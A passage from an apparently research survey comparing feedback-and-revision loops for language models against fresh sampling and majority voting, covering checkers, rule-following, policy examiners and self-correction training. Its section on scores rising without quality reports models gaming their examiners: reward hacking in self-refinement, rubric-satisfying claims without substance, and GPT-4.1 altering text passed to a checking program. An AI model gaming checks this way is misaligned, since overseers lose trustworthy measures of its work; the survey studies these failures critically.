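The verdict raised accuracy by 3.5 to 7.4 points compared with revision without a signal, except for DeepSeek-R1, which started at 94.8% and gained 1.1 points. Random guessing among the other three options would have corrected 33.3% of the wrong answers. Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1, at 41.3%, clearly beat that rate. Mistral-Large and Llama corrected about half as many as guessing would have, mostly because a model gains nothing from the verdict if it repeats its answer or picks another wrong one. Even Claude finished below the figure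 in the last column because it changed some answers after learning that they were right.

The verdict helps in two ways. It keeps the model from changing right answers, which worked for every model, and it prompts another try at wrong ones, which worked well only for the stronger models. Adding an explanation could make those retries more successful.

### Does an explanation add to the verdict?

Stechly and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and sound checkers on the four puzzle tasks described earlier. After a failed attempt, the performer got one of three messages: that the answer was wrong, what its first error was, or what all its errors were. In graph colouring, an error message names two linked points that share a colour. In planning, it names an action that isn't possible at that stage and the unmet condition. The performer had up to 15 attempts and saw all the earlier ones.

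The researchers also tested GPT-4 without any feedback, sending it the same prompt until the checker accepted an answer. In a further test, they removed the checker too and took the most common of 15 answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

| Task | One answer | Most common of 15 | 15 fresh attempts | "Wrong" | First error | All errors | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
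| Game of 24 | 5 | 6 | 28 | 36 | 38 | – | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 14 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 42 | 68 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Making fifteen attempts barely helped without a checker. With a checker, fifteen attempts scored 5 to 28 points higher than a single answer. These performers saw neither their failed answers nor any feedback, so all of this gain came from having more attempts and a way to recognise a right one.

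Explanations made a clear difference only in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. That gap is about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be chance. In the other three tasks, the three kinds of feedback scored within four points of each other, a difference chance could easily produce with 100 problems. The 25 fresh attempts scored 4 to 6 points above the best feedback in those tasks. Chance could also explain these leads, but the results provide no evidence that feedback was worth the extra computation.

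The content of the feedback mattered more in Blocksworld than Stechly and colleagues acknowledge; they conclude that it mattered little. GPT-4 might be told, for example, that the second action fails because another block is on top of the one to be moved. It already solved 40% of the problems on its first attempt, and this kind of message shows where a nearly correct plan fails. The same kind of message did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, where the actions have unfamiliar names. This suggests that an accurate explanation is useful only if the performer can act on it.

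Jiang and colleagues found much larger benefits from explanations. They gave performers up to ten rounds on nine tasks, covering maths, science, general knowledge and multiplication, with three grades of feedback:

1. The performer learned only that its answer was wrong.
2. The performer's own model wrote an explanation after seeing the correct answer and, where available, a full solution.
3. GPT-4.1 mini, which the researchers judged to be better at giving feedback, wrote the explanation from the same information.

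Better feedback led to higher final scores. On AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points (eight problems) more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Llama-4-Scout gained 33.3 points and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, the gains ranged from 6.6 to 13.1 points.

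Even so, the performers stayed below the score that Jiang and colleagues estimated they could reach by acting on all the feedback. On AIME, the best ones were still 15% to 25% short after ten rounds. To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Across four tasks, it classified 62.8% to 100% of these failures as resistance, meaning that the performer did not properly use clear, accurate feedback, and most of the rest as the result of poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels on 96% of the cases they checked.

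"Resistance" may be a misleading name for some of these failures, because a performer that receives a correct hint about a competition problem may lack the skill to carry it out rather than be sticking to a mistaken belief. The figure of 100% covers all the AIME problems that each model left unsolved, which can't be many. The researchers found no clear link between resistance and either the performers' confidence or how familiar the subject was. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so switching to another performer might sometimes work better than another round of feedback.

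### Why the two results differ

The explanations in the two experiments contained different information. A sound checker can describe what is wrong with a colouring or a plan, but it doesn't have a solution. GPT-4.1 mini had the answer to every question and the full solution to the AIME problems, so its feedback could show the performer how to solve a problem even with the final answer masked. The 26.7 points therefore measure what a performer can do with help from an examiner that has the solution, not from one that has only the rules.

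Jiang and colleagues also did not test fresh attempts with an unchanged prompt. Their baseline told the performer only that its answer was wrong, and it kept the failed answers in the prompt. Most of their performers ran at temperature 0, which leaves little variety between attempts. Some of the benefit of feedback might have come from new wording that pushed the performer away from its earlier answer.

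Cupiał and colleagues come closer to testing what an examiner can add by itself. In the condition without a reference answer, where a program still gave the verdicts, they compared ten attempts without feedback, ten with feedback from a copy of the performer, and ten with feedback from whichever of the study's 13 models helped that performer most. The table gives the average percentage solved.

| Task | Retry with no feedback | Feedback from itself | Feedback from the best examiner |
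|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level maths | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Feedback from the same model added 0.6 to 8.7 points, and feedback from the best examiner added 9.6 to 16.6. So an explanation can help even when the examiner who wrote it has never seen the answer, as long as that examiner is good enough.

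The comparison favors the best examiner in two ways. Choosing the best examiner for each performer after seeing the results selects for lucky scores as well as good feedback. And if that examiner is a much stronger model, it might have solved more of the problems by answering them itself. The performer mattered more than the examiner. GPT-OSS-120B had a better first attempt than Gemma4-31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead. A model's first score is a poor guide to how well it will do in a loop.

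Newer performers also benefit from a good description of their mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in 2,000 answers and asked two models to improve them. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts becomes a command to delete all accounts. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

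The model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback could target the error exactly. An ordinary examiner has to find the error first. This can be difficult even with a corrected version to compare. In Gemini 3 Flash's cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time. Planted errors also favour revision over a fresh start. The original answers came from a strong model and were mostly sound, so a new attempt would probably not contain the planted mistake.

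### What the same budget buys without feedback

A fair test allows the alternative to feedback as many model calls or tokens as the loop uses. When answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, the simplest alternative is majority voting, which means asking the model the same question several times and returning the most common answer. This requires no examiner or answer key.

Huang and colleagues compared majority voting among independent answers with debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies that debated for two rounds produced nine responses in total and reached 83.0%. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%, and a vote among three reached 82.5%. The second round of debate used three more responses but did not raise the score, which was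 83.2% after the first round.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) extended this comparison to loops in which a model criticises its own work. Three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answered 150 problems each from GSM8K and a harder maths test. Mirzaei counted every token generated, including critiques, and compared each method's accuracy with that of majority voting using the same number of tokens. No method was reliably more accurate than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably less accurate. Voting was more accurate in all 18 comparisons that involved a model inspecting its own output, although only two differences remained significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

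Larger models were better at choosing between their own answers but not at rewriting them. When the smallest model picked the best of eight answers, it scored 8.0 and 11.3 points below simple voting over the same eight. At 7 billion parameters, the gap was 2 points or less. Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retries were still 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting at that size. Counting input tokens would probably have widened their gap to voting, because revision prompts include earlier answers and comments.

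The ordinary version of Reflexion did better because the smallest model judged all of its answers correct, so the loop never retried and used no more compute than a single answer with a brief check. Accuracy and compute figures alone would not have shown that the examiner accepted everything.

Majority voting works poorly when the right answer rarely comes up or can take many forms, because it won't be the most common answer. Voting can't choose between poems, since no two will match, and it barely helped GPT-4 on the puzzles in the previous table. Loops can help more on such tasks if the examiner is reliable.

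### Repairing code or writing it again

Programming is a good place to compare revision with fresh attempts, because tests can check the results of both. According to *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a 2024 study by Olausson and colleagues reported that extra independent samples worked better than self-repair once the compute used for feedback was counted.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared four kinds of retry to find which parts of feedback help. Small coding models wrote short Python programs for 378 tasks, and each failed program led to up to eight retries of one kind. The model saw either the original prompt alone, its failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the failed program with the actual test output, or the same plus an instruction to diagnose the fault first. The notice serves as a placebo because it looks like feedback but doesn't describe the fault.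 The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Qwen2.5-Coder size | No retry | Original prompt alone | "Wrong" notice | Test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, retrying with test output appears to add 12.2 points compared with no retry, but it scores 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. The test output gave the input that failed, the expected result and the actual result, yet it was never significantly better than a bare notice of failure. Verma took these examples from the tests that decided the final score, so any leakage would have favoured test output over fresh attempts.

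Verma attributes this to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it. With the program in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Adding other tasks' correct solutions to the prompt had no measurable effect, so the prompt's length was probably not the cause. Asking for a diagnosis reduced the copying, but it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as fresh attempts and did not reliably improve on their results.

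In two families of models, seeing a failed program did the least harm to the models with the best first attempts. This may be because a strong model's failed program is usually close to a working one. These results don't settle whether repair becomes better than a fresh attempt for models larger than 7 billion parameters.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found some evidence that feedback helps more than simply trying again. Four models were given 164 programming problems, with either five attempts with error messages or five independent attempts at each. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems with error messages and 90.9% with independent attempts, while Llama 4 Scout solved 89.6% and 86.0%. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, did worse with error messages, solving 76.8% compared with 79.9%.

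These leads amount to four and six problems, and two runs of the same method can differ by as much. With the same repair prompt, Llama 3.3 70B solved 90.9% of the problems after two repairs in one run and 87.8% in another. Repair also used a temperature of 0, while fresh attempts used 0.8, so error messages weren't the only difference between them.

Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than fresh attempts, but this saving seems to come from when each method stopped. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh-attempt method appears to have generated all five programs for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, that means 820 programs at about 280 tokens each, counting the prompt, compared with 236 programs at about 475 tokens each for repair. If fresh attempts had also stopped at the first success and needed the same number of programs as repair, they would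 have used about 66,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair.

Repair worked better when the error message pointed to the cause. Models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, which the message identifies. They fixed about 45% of programs that ran but gave a wrong result, where the message reveals little about the cause. A language-model examiner could be most useful for this second kind of error, since it can explain faulty logic, as the newer models in Farrag's experiment did. But none of these equal-cost comparisons paired a performer with a separate, stronger examiner or used a leading model from 2026.

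Besides repairing an answer or starting over, a model can keep the steps before its first error and redo the rest. Samanta and colleagues had the performer write its reasoning in numbered steps. When an answer was wrong, the model had to identify the first faulty step, and a program deleted that step and everything after it. The model then continued from the remaining steps without seeing its mistake, which could otherwise have influenced the new attempt. With truthful verdicts, the method corrected 34% more wrong answers than the same procedure applied to reasoning without numbered steps.

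When cutting left only correct steps, the model was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer as when an error remained. Three Claude models located the first error, so this comparison relies on their judgment. An examiner that identifies the first wrong step could therefore be useful even if it can't explain how to fix it.

### When should the loop stop?

With a sound checker, the only reason to stop retrying is to save time and computation. Most of the benefit comes early. In tests by Cupiał and colleagues, the second attempt brought 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain from ten attempts, and the first five brought 70.8% to 86.8%. Arimbur found that two repairs brought 76% to 95% of the gain from four. Verma concludes that going beyond about two retries is not worthwhile, but the first two brought only about half of the gain in that experiment.

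Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the easy problems are solved first. Those left in the eighth round were harder from the start, so the success rate can be low even if feedback still helps. At each round, it is more useful to compare another revision with a fresh attempt on the same remaining problems. If a revision uses twice as much compute as a fresh attempt, it should be at least twice as likely to succeed.

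Repeated answers are a good reason to change method. Jiang and colleagues tried raising the temperature a little each round, which made the answers more varied but barely improved accuracy. Generating 25 answers each round, discarding any the performer had already tried and picking one of the rest at random worked better. Final scores still fell short of the estimated ceiling, and generating that many answers takes a lot of computation. Removing the failed attempts from the prompt is a way to reduce repetition with less computation.

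Extra rounds can do harm when the examiner makes mistakes. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), which studied programs that draw diagrams, recommends treating the examiner's acceptance with caution, because accepting an answer too early ends refinement. It also recommends using the examiner mainly as a critic for weak performers and as a more selective stop signal for strong ones. This fits the update rule, since a strong performer has more right answers that revision could make wrong.

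Examiners may also become less reliable as the loop goes on. In experiments by Samanta and colleagues, models checking their own answers recognised a shrinking share of the right answers in later rounds, though they flagged a growing share of the wrong ones. Selection could explain part of the decline, because right answers that the examiner accepts leave the loop, while those it finds hard to recognise stay.

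A system can decide when to stop sampling without an examiner. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) describes two earlier methods, Adaptive-Consistency and ESC, that stop once enough independent answers agree. Easy questions then need only a few attempts, which leaves more attempts for hard ones.

The five-turn limit in Rule-Guided Feedback comes from tests in which the examiner usually had the reference answer, so its verdicts were mostly reliable and extra turns carried little risk. An examiner that has only the rules would need a separate test, and its best limit might be only one or two revisions.

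## Does the loop make answers follow written rules?

A loop can make answers follow written rules much more closely if the performer is told which rules it broke and the examiner's verdicts are reliable. A short program usually checks rules about length or required words better than a language model does. Rules about tone, relevance or thoroughness require judgment, and the examiner's scores on them can rise without the answers improving.

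An answer can be correct and still break the rules. In the maths dialogue from Diallo and colleagues, the answer "$18" was correct but left out the working that the rules required. A legal essay can include every required section and still misstate the law.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates logic rules, which a program can check, from semantic rules such as "keep a positive tone", which need judgment. Many real requirements, such as naming three relevant risks in a report, combine the two.

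### Naming the broken rules

*RefineBench*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including California bar exam essays, essay questions from Korean universities and proofs in statistics. Each problem has a checklist averaging 9.9 yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Each model gave a first answer and could revise it up to four times, and GPT-4.1 graded each version.

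The researchers varied what the performer learned after its first answer:

- With no guidance, it could revise or stop, but it learned nothing about its errors.
- With the whole checklist, it saw every item but no grades, so it had to find its own failures.
- With the failed items, it received each one as an instruction, such as "The response should accurately" describe some point.

The table gives the percentage of answers that met every item. Lee and colleagues report the whole-checklist condition for only two models.

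| Model | First answer | No guidance | Whole checklist | Failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers met 72.5% of the individual items. On its own, it rarely found the items it had missed, and after unguided revision its answers met 71.4%. Unguided revision lowered Llama 4 Maverick's share of items met from 47.3% to 37.5%. Law was a partial exception, as unguided revision there raised the share of answers that passed by 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 points for Gemini.

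In another test, the performer received feedback from only half of each checklist. The models fixed the problems the feedback named but struggled with the rest. So an examiner with an incomplete list of rules will probably get an answer that meets the listed rules and misses the others.

Two features of the experiment raised the 94.7% above what an ordinary loop would achieve. First, language models wrote most of the checklists after reading each question and its reference answer, and the researchers then edited the items. Some items leak part of the solution. For one statistics problem, an item about auxiliary variables uses the exact quantity from the reference proof as its example. Another item names the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which the counterexamples depend on. A user with a new question could write general rules for a good proof, but not items that depend on knowing the solution.

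GPT-4.1 also chose which items to send back and gave the final score. If it wrongly accepts an item, the performer gets no feedback on it, and the mistake counts as a success. Its verdicts matched human judgment on 90 of 100 sampled items. At that rate, it would misjudge about one item on a typical checklist, so the share of answers that a person would pass on every item could be well below 94.7%.

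### Do the rules or the examiner do the work?

After one revision, showing a model the whole checklist helped nearly as much as showing it the items an examiner had marked as failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 70.7% of the problems with the whole checklist and 76.4% with the failed items. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with the whole checklist, at 45.0% compared with 43.2%.

The examiner mattered more in later rounds. Over the next three revisions, Gemini gained 5.1 points when given only the checklist and 18.3 when told which items it had failed, while Llama gained 3.2 and 26.5. A performer with only the checklist probably stops improving once it counts every item as met, whereas the examiner's verdicts show it which items it still fails.

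Lee and colleagues did not show any performer the checklist before its first answer. Showing it then might have produced part of the gain without any revision. Huang and colleagues tested this possibility on CommonGen-Hard, a task in which the model must write coherent text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The score measures how many of the concepts the text covers.

Madaan and colleagues reported a large gain from self-correction on this task. However, their first prompt did not clearly require the text to include every concept, and this requirement became clear only in the feedback. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that includes all the concepts.

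| First prompt | First answer | After the correction loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun with GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the clearer requirement | 81.8 | 75.1 |

The clearer prompt scored almost 15 points higher than the best result from the original loop, with one model call instead of seven. Adding the loop to the clearer prompt lowered the score by 6.7 points, possibly because rewriting a paragraph to add a missing word can remove a word that was already there. GPT-3.5 also had to find the missing words itself, which a simple program does without error.

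If a loop wins only because its feedback reveals a requirement, the user could have stated that requirement at the start.

### Requests with several requirements

Models often break rules that are already in the prompt. In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) collected 302 requests that real users had sent to AI assistants, with 1,055 requirements among them. One user wanted a funny, mean, holiday-themed Twitter post with no hashtags. All four models the researchers tried used hashtags anyway, and GPT-4-Turbo's post ended with "#NoTagNeeded". GPT-4 missed at least one requirement in 21% of the 302 requests.

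In their loop, a model first breaks the request into a list of requirements. The examiner checks the answer against each requirement and lists the ones the answer fails. The performer then rewrites the answer. This repeats for up to ten rounds. The performer was Mistral 7B, a small open model. The researchers also ran the loop on IFEval, a set of 541 artificial instructions with requirements that a program can check.

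The table gives the percentage of requests for which the answer met every requirement. In all rows, the first prompt included a reminder to follow all the requirements. This reminder alone raised the score by 1.6 points on the real requests but did not raise it on IFEval.

| Examiner | Source of the requirement list | Real requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Mistral itself | Mistral | 75.2 | 60.1 |
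| Mistral, trained to judge | Mistral | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| Mistral itself | The test's own list | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Mistral, trained to judge | The test's own list | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4 | The test's own list | – | 68.2 |
| The grader itself | The test's own list | 93.7 | 80.4 |

Mistral's answers did not improve when it examined them against its own list. Training it to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's judgments added 3.7 points on the real requests, but that is a difference of 11 requests, small enough to be chance. The scores also come from the best round, which inflates the results for every version of the loop.

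The last row shows how Mistral scored when its feedback came from the same grader that awarded the final score. That grader was GPT-4-Turbo for the real requests and a program for IFEval. The 93.7% on the real requests therefore partly measures how well Mistral fitted its answers to that particular grader. Ferraz and colleagues call both results unrealistic upper limits, but the IFEval result is closer to real use than that label suggests, because a program such as a word counter works as well on new requests as on test questions.

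Following the rules more closely did not always make the answers better. Another language model compared the first and final versions of each revised answer for overall quality. On IFEval, with the program as examiner, this model preferred the revision 20.4% of the time and the original 30.6%. On the real requests, it preferred the revision 33.3% of the time and the original 22.2%. Ferraz and colleagues attribute the losses on IFEval to its harder and sometimes impossible requirements.

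People also disagree about whether an answer meets an ordinary requirement. Two groups of annotators judged the same answers to real requests, and their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so no examiner can match both groups on every answer.

### Program checks and model examiners

Su and colleagues measured how much programs improve an examiner. They assembled 820 pairs of instructions and texts. Each instruction had two to ten requirements, and 429 of the texts broke at least one.

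In their system, a language model splits the instruction into rules and sorts them into logic and semantic rules. It writes a short Python program to test the text against each logic rule, and a question for a language model to answer about each semantic rule. A logic solver then combines the results, which matters when an instruction says "either" or "if".

The table compares four ways of using GPT-4.1 as the examiner. Each percentage is a share of either the 429 texts that broke a rule or the 391 that broke none.

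| Method | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole text | 80.9% | 0.5% |
| One verdict, with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 9.6% | 44.2% |
| A model verdict on each rule, combined by the solver | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| Programs for logic rules, model verdicts for semantic rules | 5.4% | 4.6% |

When GPT-4.1 gave one simple verdict, it passed four in five of the texts that broke a rule. It tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. The optimised prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, and only the programs kept both error rates near 5%. The test suits programs, though, because eight of its ten rule types are logic rules. The other two, topic and tone, are among the least subjective semantic rules.

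*Logical AI OS* (2026) reports the same weakness. Models were close to chance at judging their own compliance and had the most trouble with length. The paper notes that an earlier study had found both problems.

The loop can still get wrong results from a checking program. In all 23 of the remaining false acceptances, GPT-4.1 had changed the text while passing it to the program, and the changed version met the rules. Using ordinary code to pass the text unchanged would prevent this. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse with programs than without them. It often misclassified semantic rules as logic rules, then wrote a crude keyword search to decide whether a text was about a topic such as education.

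In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave five models a harder task. Each model wrote one to six general programs to predict whether answers followed the varied instructions in IFBench, another test of instruction following. The researchers scored the programs with F1, which reaches 100 only if they accept every good answer and no bad ones.

The first drafts of the programs scored between 25.7 and 41.1. The models then used their programs' errors on labelled answers to revise the code, which raised the scores to between 39.5 and 81.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best set of programs, which scored 79.5 on answers from a model the programs had not been tuned on. So programs written by a model need testing on labelled answers before a loop relies on them.

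A program can also write the feedback. In an example from *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program counts the different words in a text, and a template turns the result into a sentence that includes the required number. This gives the performer an exact target with no risk that a language model will miscount.

Su and colleagues ran a small test of how much such detail helps. They took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and had it revise its answers. When the feedback named the broken rules, all nine answers passed in fewer than five rounds. When the feedback indicated only that an answer had failed, three still hadn't passed after 15 rounds. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference fits the RefineBench results.

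### Company policies

An agent, a model that acts through software, can break a rule with its actions as well as its words. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested airline customer-service agents that had to follow a written company policy. Before the agent books, changes or cancels anything, an examiner reads the policy, a checklist and the conversation with the customer. It either allows the action or blocks it and explains what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. The same model serves as both agent and examiner.

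The researchers compared this examiner with ToolGuard, a set of programs that check the details of a proposed action but can't read the conversation. In 24 of the 50 tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. In the other 26, the agent should follow the proper steps and then act. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent handled correctly in all four attempts.

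| Agent | No examiner | Program checks (ToolGuard) | Model examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

The model examiner kept the agents from breaking the policy but did little to help them serve customers with legitimate requests. With it, all three agents handled all 24 tasks with forbidden requests correctly in every attempt. Without it, GPT-5.4 and Gemini had done so on 18 tasks and Claude on 23. On the 26 tasks that required action, GPT-5.4 stayed at 5 and Gemini at 6, while Claude rose from 13 to 15.

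Each agent improved by three to six tasks. Taken separately, some of these gains could be due to chance, but the combined result for the three agents is statistically significant. GPT-5.4 also improved modestly on similar tasks in retail and telecoms.

ToolGuard prevented some violations too, but it blocked so many legitimate actions that Claude's successes on the 26 action tasks fell from 13 to 5. This happened because ToolGuard received only the booking details, which aren't enough to check the roughly two thirds of the policy's requirements that concern procedure, such as offering insurance and recording the customer's reply. When Kang and colleagues ran a version of their own examiner without the conversation, none of 104 attempts at the action tasks succeeded, compared with 26% when the conversation was included.

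Giving the examiner the original policy as well as the checklist also helped. The examiner blocked 60.1% of the agent's attempted actions with the checklist alone and 44.1% with both, because the policy gave it the context to recognise when an item did not apply. A checklist makes rules easier to apply, but it can leave out the policy's exceptions and reasons.

### When scores rise and quality doesn't

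A performer that keeps revising to satisfy an examiner may follow the rules as the examiner applies them but miss their purpose. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports this happening with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model edited each essay five times, while another copy scored every version and suggested improvements. Both used the same rubric, a scoring guide that covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Annotators with a humanities background then scored the essays with that rubric, without seeing earlier versions.

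When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the examiner's scores rose well above those given by humans, which levelled off and then fell for the last version. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar, the item closest to a fixed rule and so the one an examiner has the least room to misread.

The examiner's knowledge of earlier drafts seems to have contributed to the gap. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay separately, without the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. When the performer and examiner saw different amounts of the history, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 essays in each setting, a moderate gap could have gone undetected. GPT-4 had a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and the human scores for its essays rose towards the end.

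Rule-Guided Feedback also uses one model as both performer and examiner, with a shared history, although the reference answer limits the risk in four of its tasks. For sonnets, a final check by an examiner that is given only the finished poem would be a safeguard that is easy to add.

A much larger gap appeared in a loop that rewrote an agent's instructions instead of a single answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that the share of the agent's explanations that a model examiner passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent was no more precise at identifying problems than before, and its explanations had only shifted to wording the examiner favoured.

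Other errors in the same project show how an examiner can apply a rule and miss its point. One agent reviewed a contract and correctly flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal, but the examiner failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. The examiner also gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, though the program would eventually run out of memory and crash, and a human expert gave it 1.

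Wahi revised the software examiner's prompt four times, adding tighter definitions and score limits for known faults, but its agreement with the reference scores did not improve. Making the examiner write its reasons before the score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Mahmud also got an improvement from this change on hardware designs. But Wahi's gain is only five more exact matches among 54 collections of code, and human experts had directly scored just 15 of the 54.

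The main remedy in Wahi's system, PROCTOR, is to take the final decision away from the model examiner. Programs check every proposed change for faults such as broken formatting, and the examiner can't overrule them. PROCTOR keeps a change only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall. In roughly 50 rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes.

The system also hides some test cases from the models that propose changes, to reveal improvements that don't carry over to other cases. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of a real improvement, although 10.5 points is a difference of only two hidden cases. Hidden cases can't expose a bias that the examiner applies to every case. Detecting such a bias requires comparing the examiner's verdicts with more reliable ones.

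Two studies of models trained with written rubrics check the original examiner's verdicts by having stronger examiners regrade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the share of rules that the original examiner marks as met but a stronger model from another family rejects. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and requires a unanimous verdict on each rule. Neither study assumes that the stronger examiners are always right, so some human grading is still useful.

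Asking the examiner for evidence can also narrow the gap. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers increasingly included claims to satisfy the rubric but left out the explanation it required, and the examiner could still give them high scores. Scores fell when the examiner had to quote the text that met each rule and give no credit for claims alone. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the answer, much as *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) checks facts that a model extracts from documents. Deciding whether the quoted passage satisfies the rule still takes judgment.

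## How are these loops trained and used in working systems?

Most of the loops described so far use prompts to make ordinary models criticise and revise answers. Developers can also train a model for either role. In published tests, revision caused errors without training but modestly improved answers with it, and a small trained examiner outperformed a much larger untrained one. Training can also make the loop unnecessary in everyday use, because a performer trained on its revised answers can give similar ones at the first attempt.

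Much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method, trains the model to imitate examples.

### Training a performer to revise

Examples of good revisions are not enough to teach a model to revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition maths problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to fix any it found. They did not tell it whether the solution was correct, so it had to act as its own examiner.

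The researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own successful corrections. It learned to change answers, including right ones. When they added examples in which both the first and revised answers were right, it mostly stopped changing its answers. The examples also contained mistakes the model had made before fine-tuning, which differed from those it made afterward.

Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages:

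1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model.
2. Both answers earn a reward, and the second gets a bonus proportional to its reward minus the reward for the first. Correcting a wrong answer therefore earns extra, and spoiling a right one costs extra.

Without these measures, the model can do equally well in training by giving its best answer first and never changing it. Training rewards are based on an answer key, which the model can't access when tested. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns show retention and recovery, calculated from the published results.

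| Training | First answer | After revision | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 9.7 |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 64.6 | 12.1 |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 95.9 | 5.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 97.7 | 14.5 |

At the untrained model's rates, revision would help only a performer whose accuracy is below about 24%, compared with a threshold of about 86% at SCoRe's rates.

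However, much of the improvement came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a single answer reached 61.8% without revision. SCoRe finished 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 of the 500 test problems, which could be chance. A comparison using 32 answers per problem is stronger evidence that revision helps. Majority voting among 32 fresh answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Both methods produced the same number of answers, but revision may have used more tokens because its prompts are longer.

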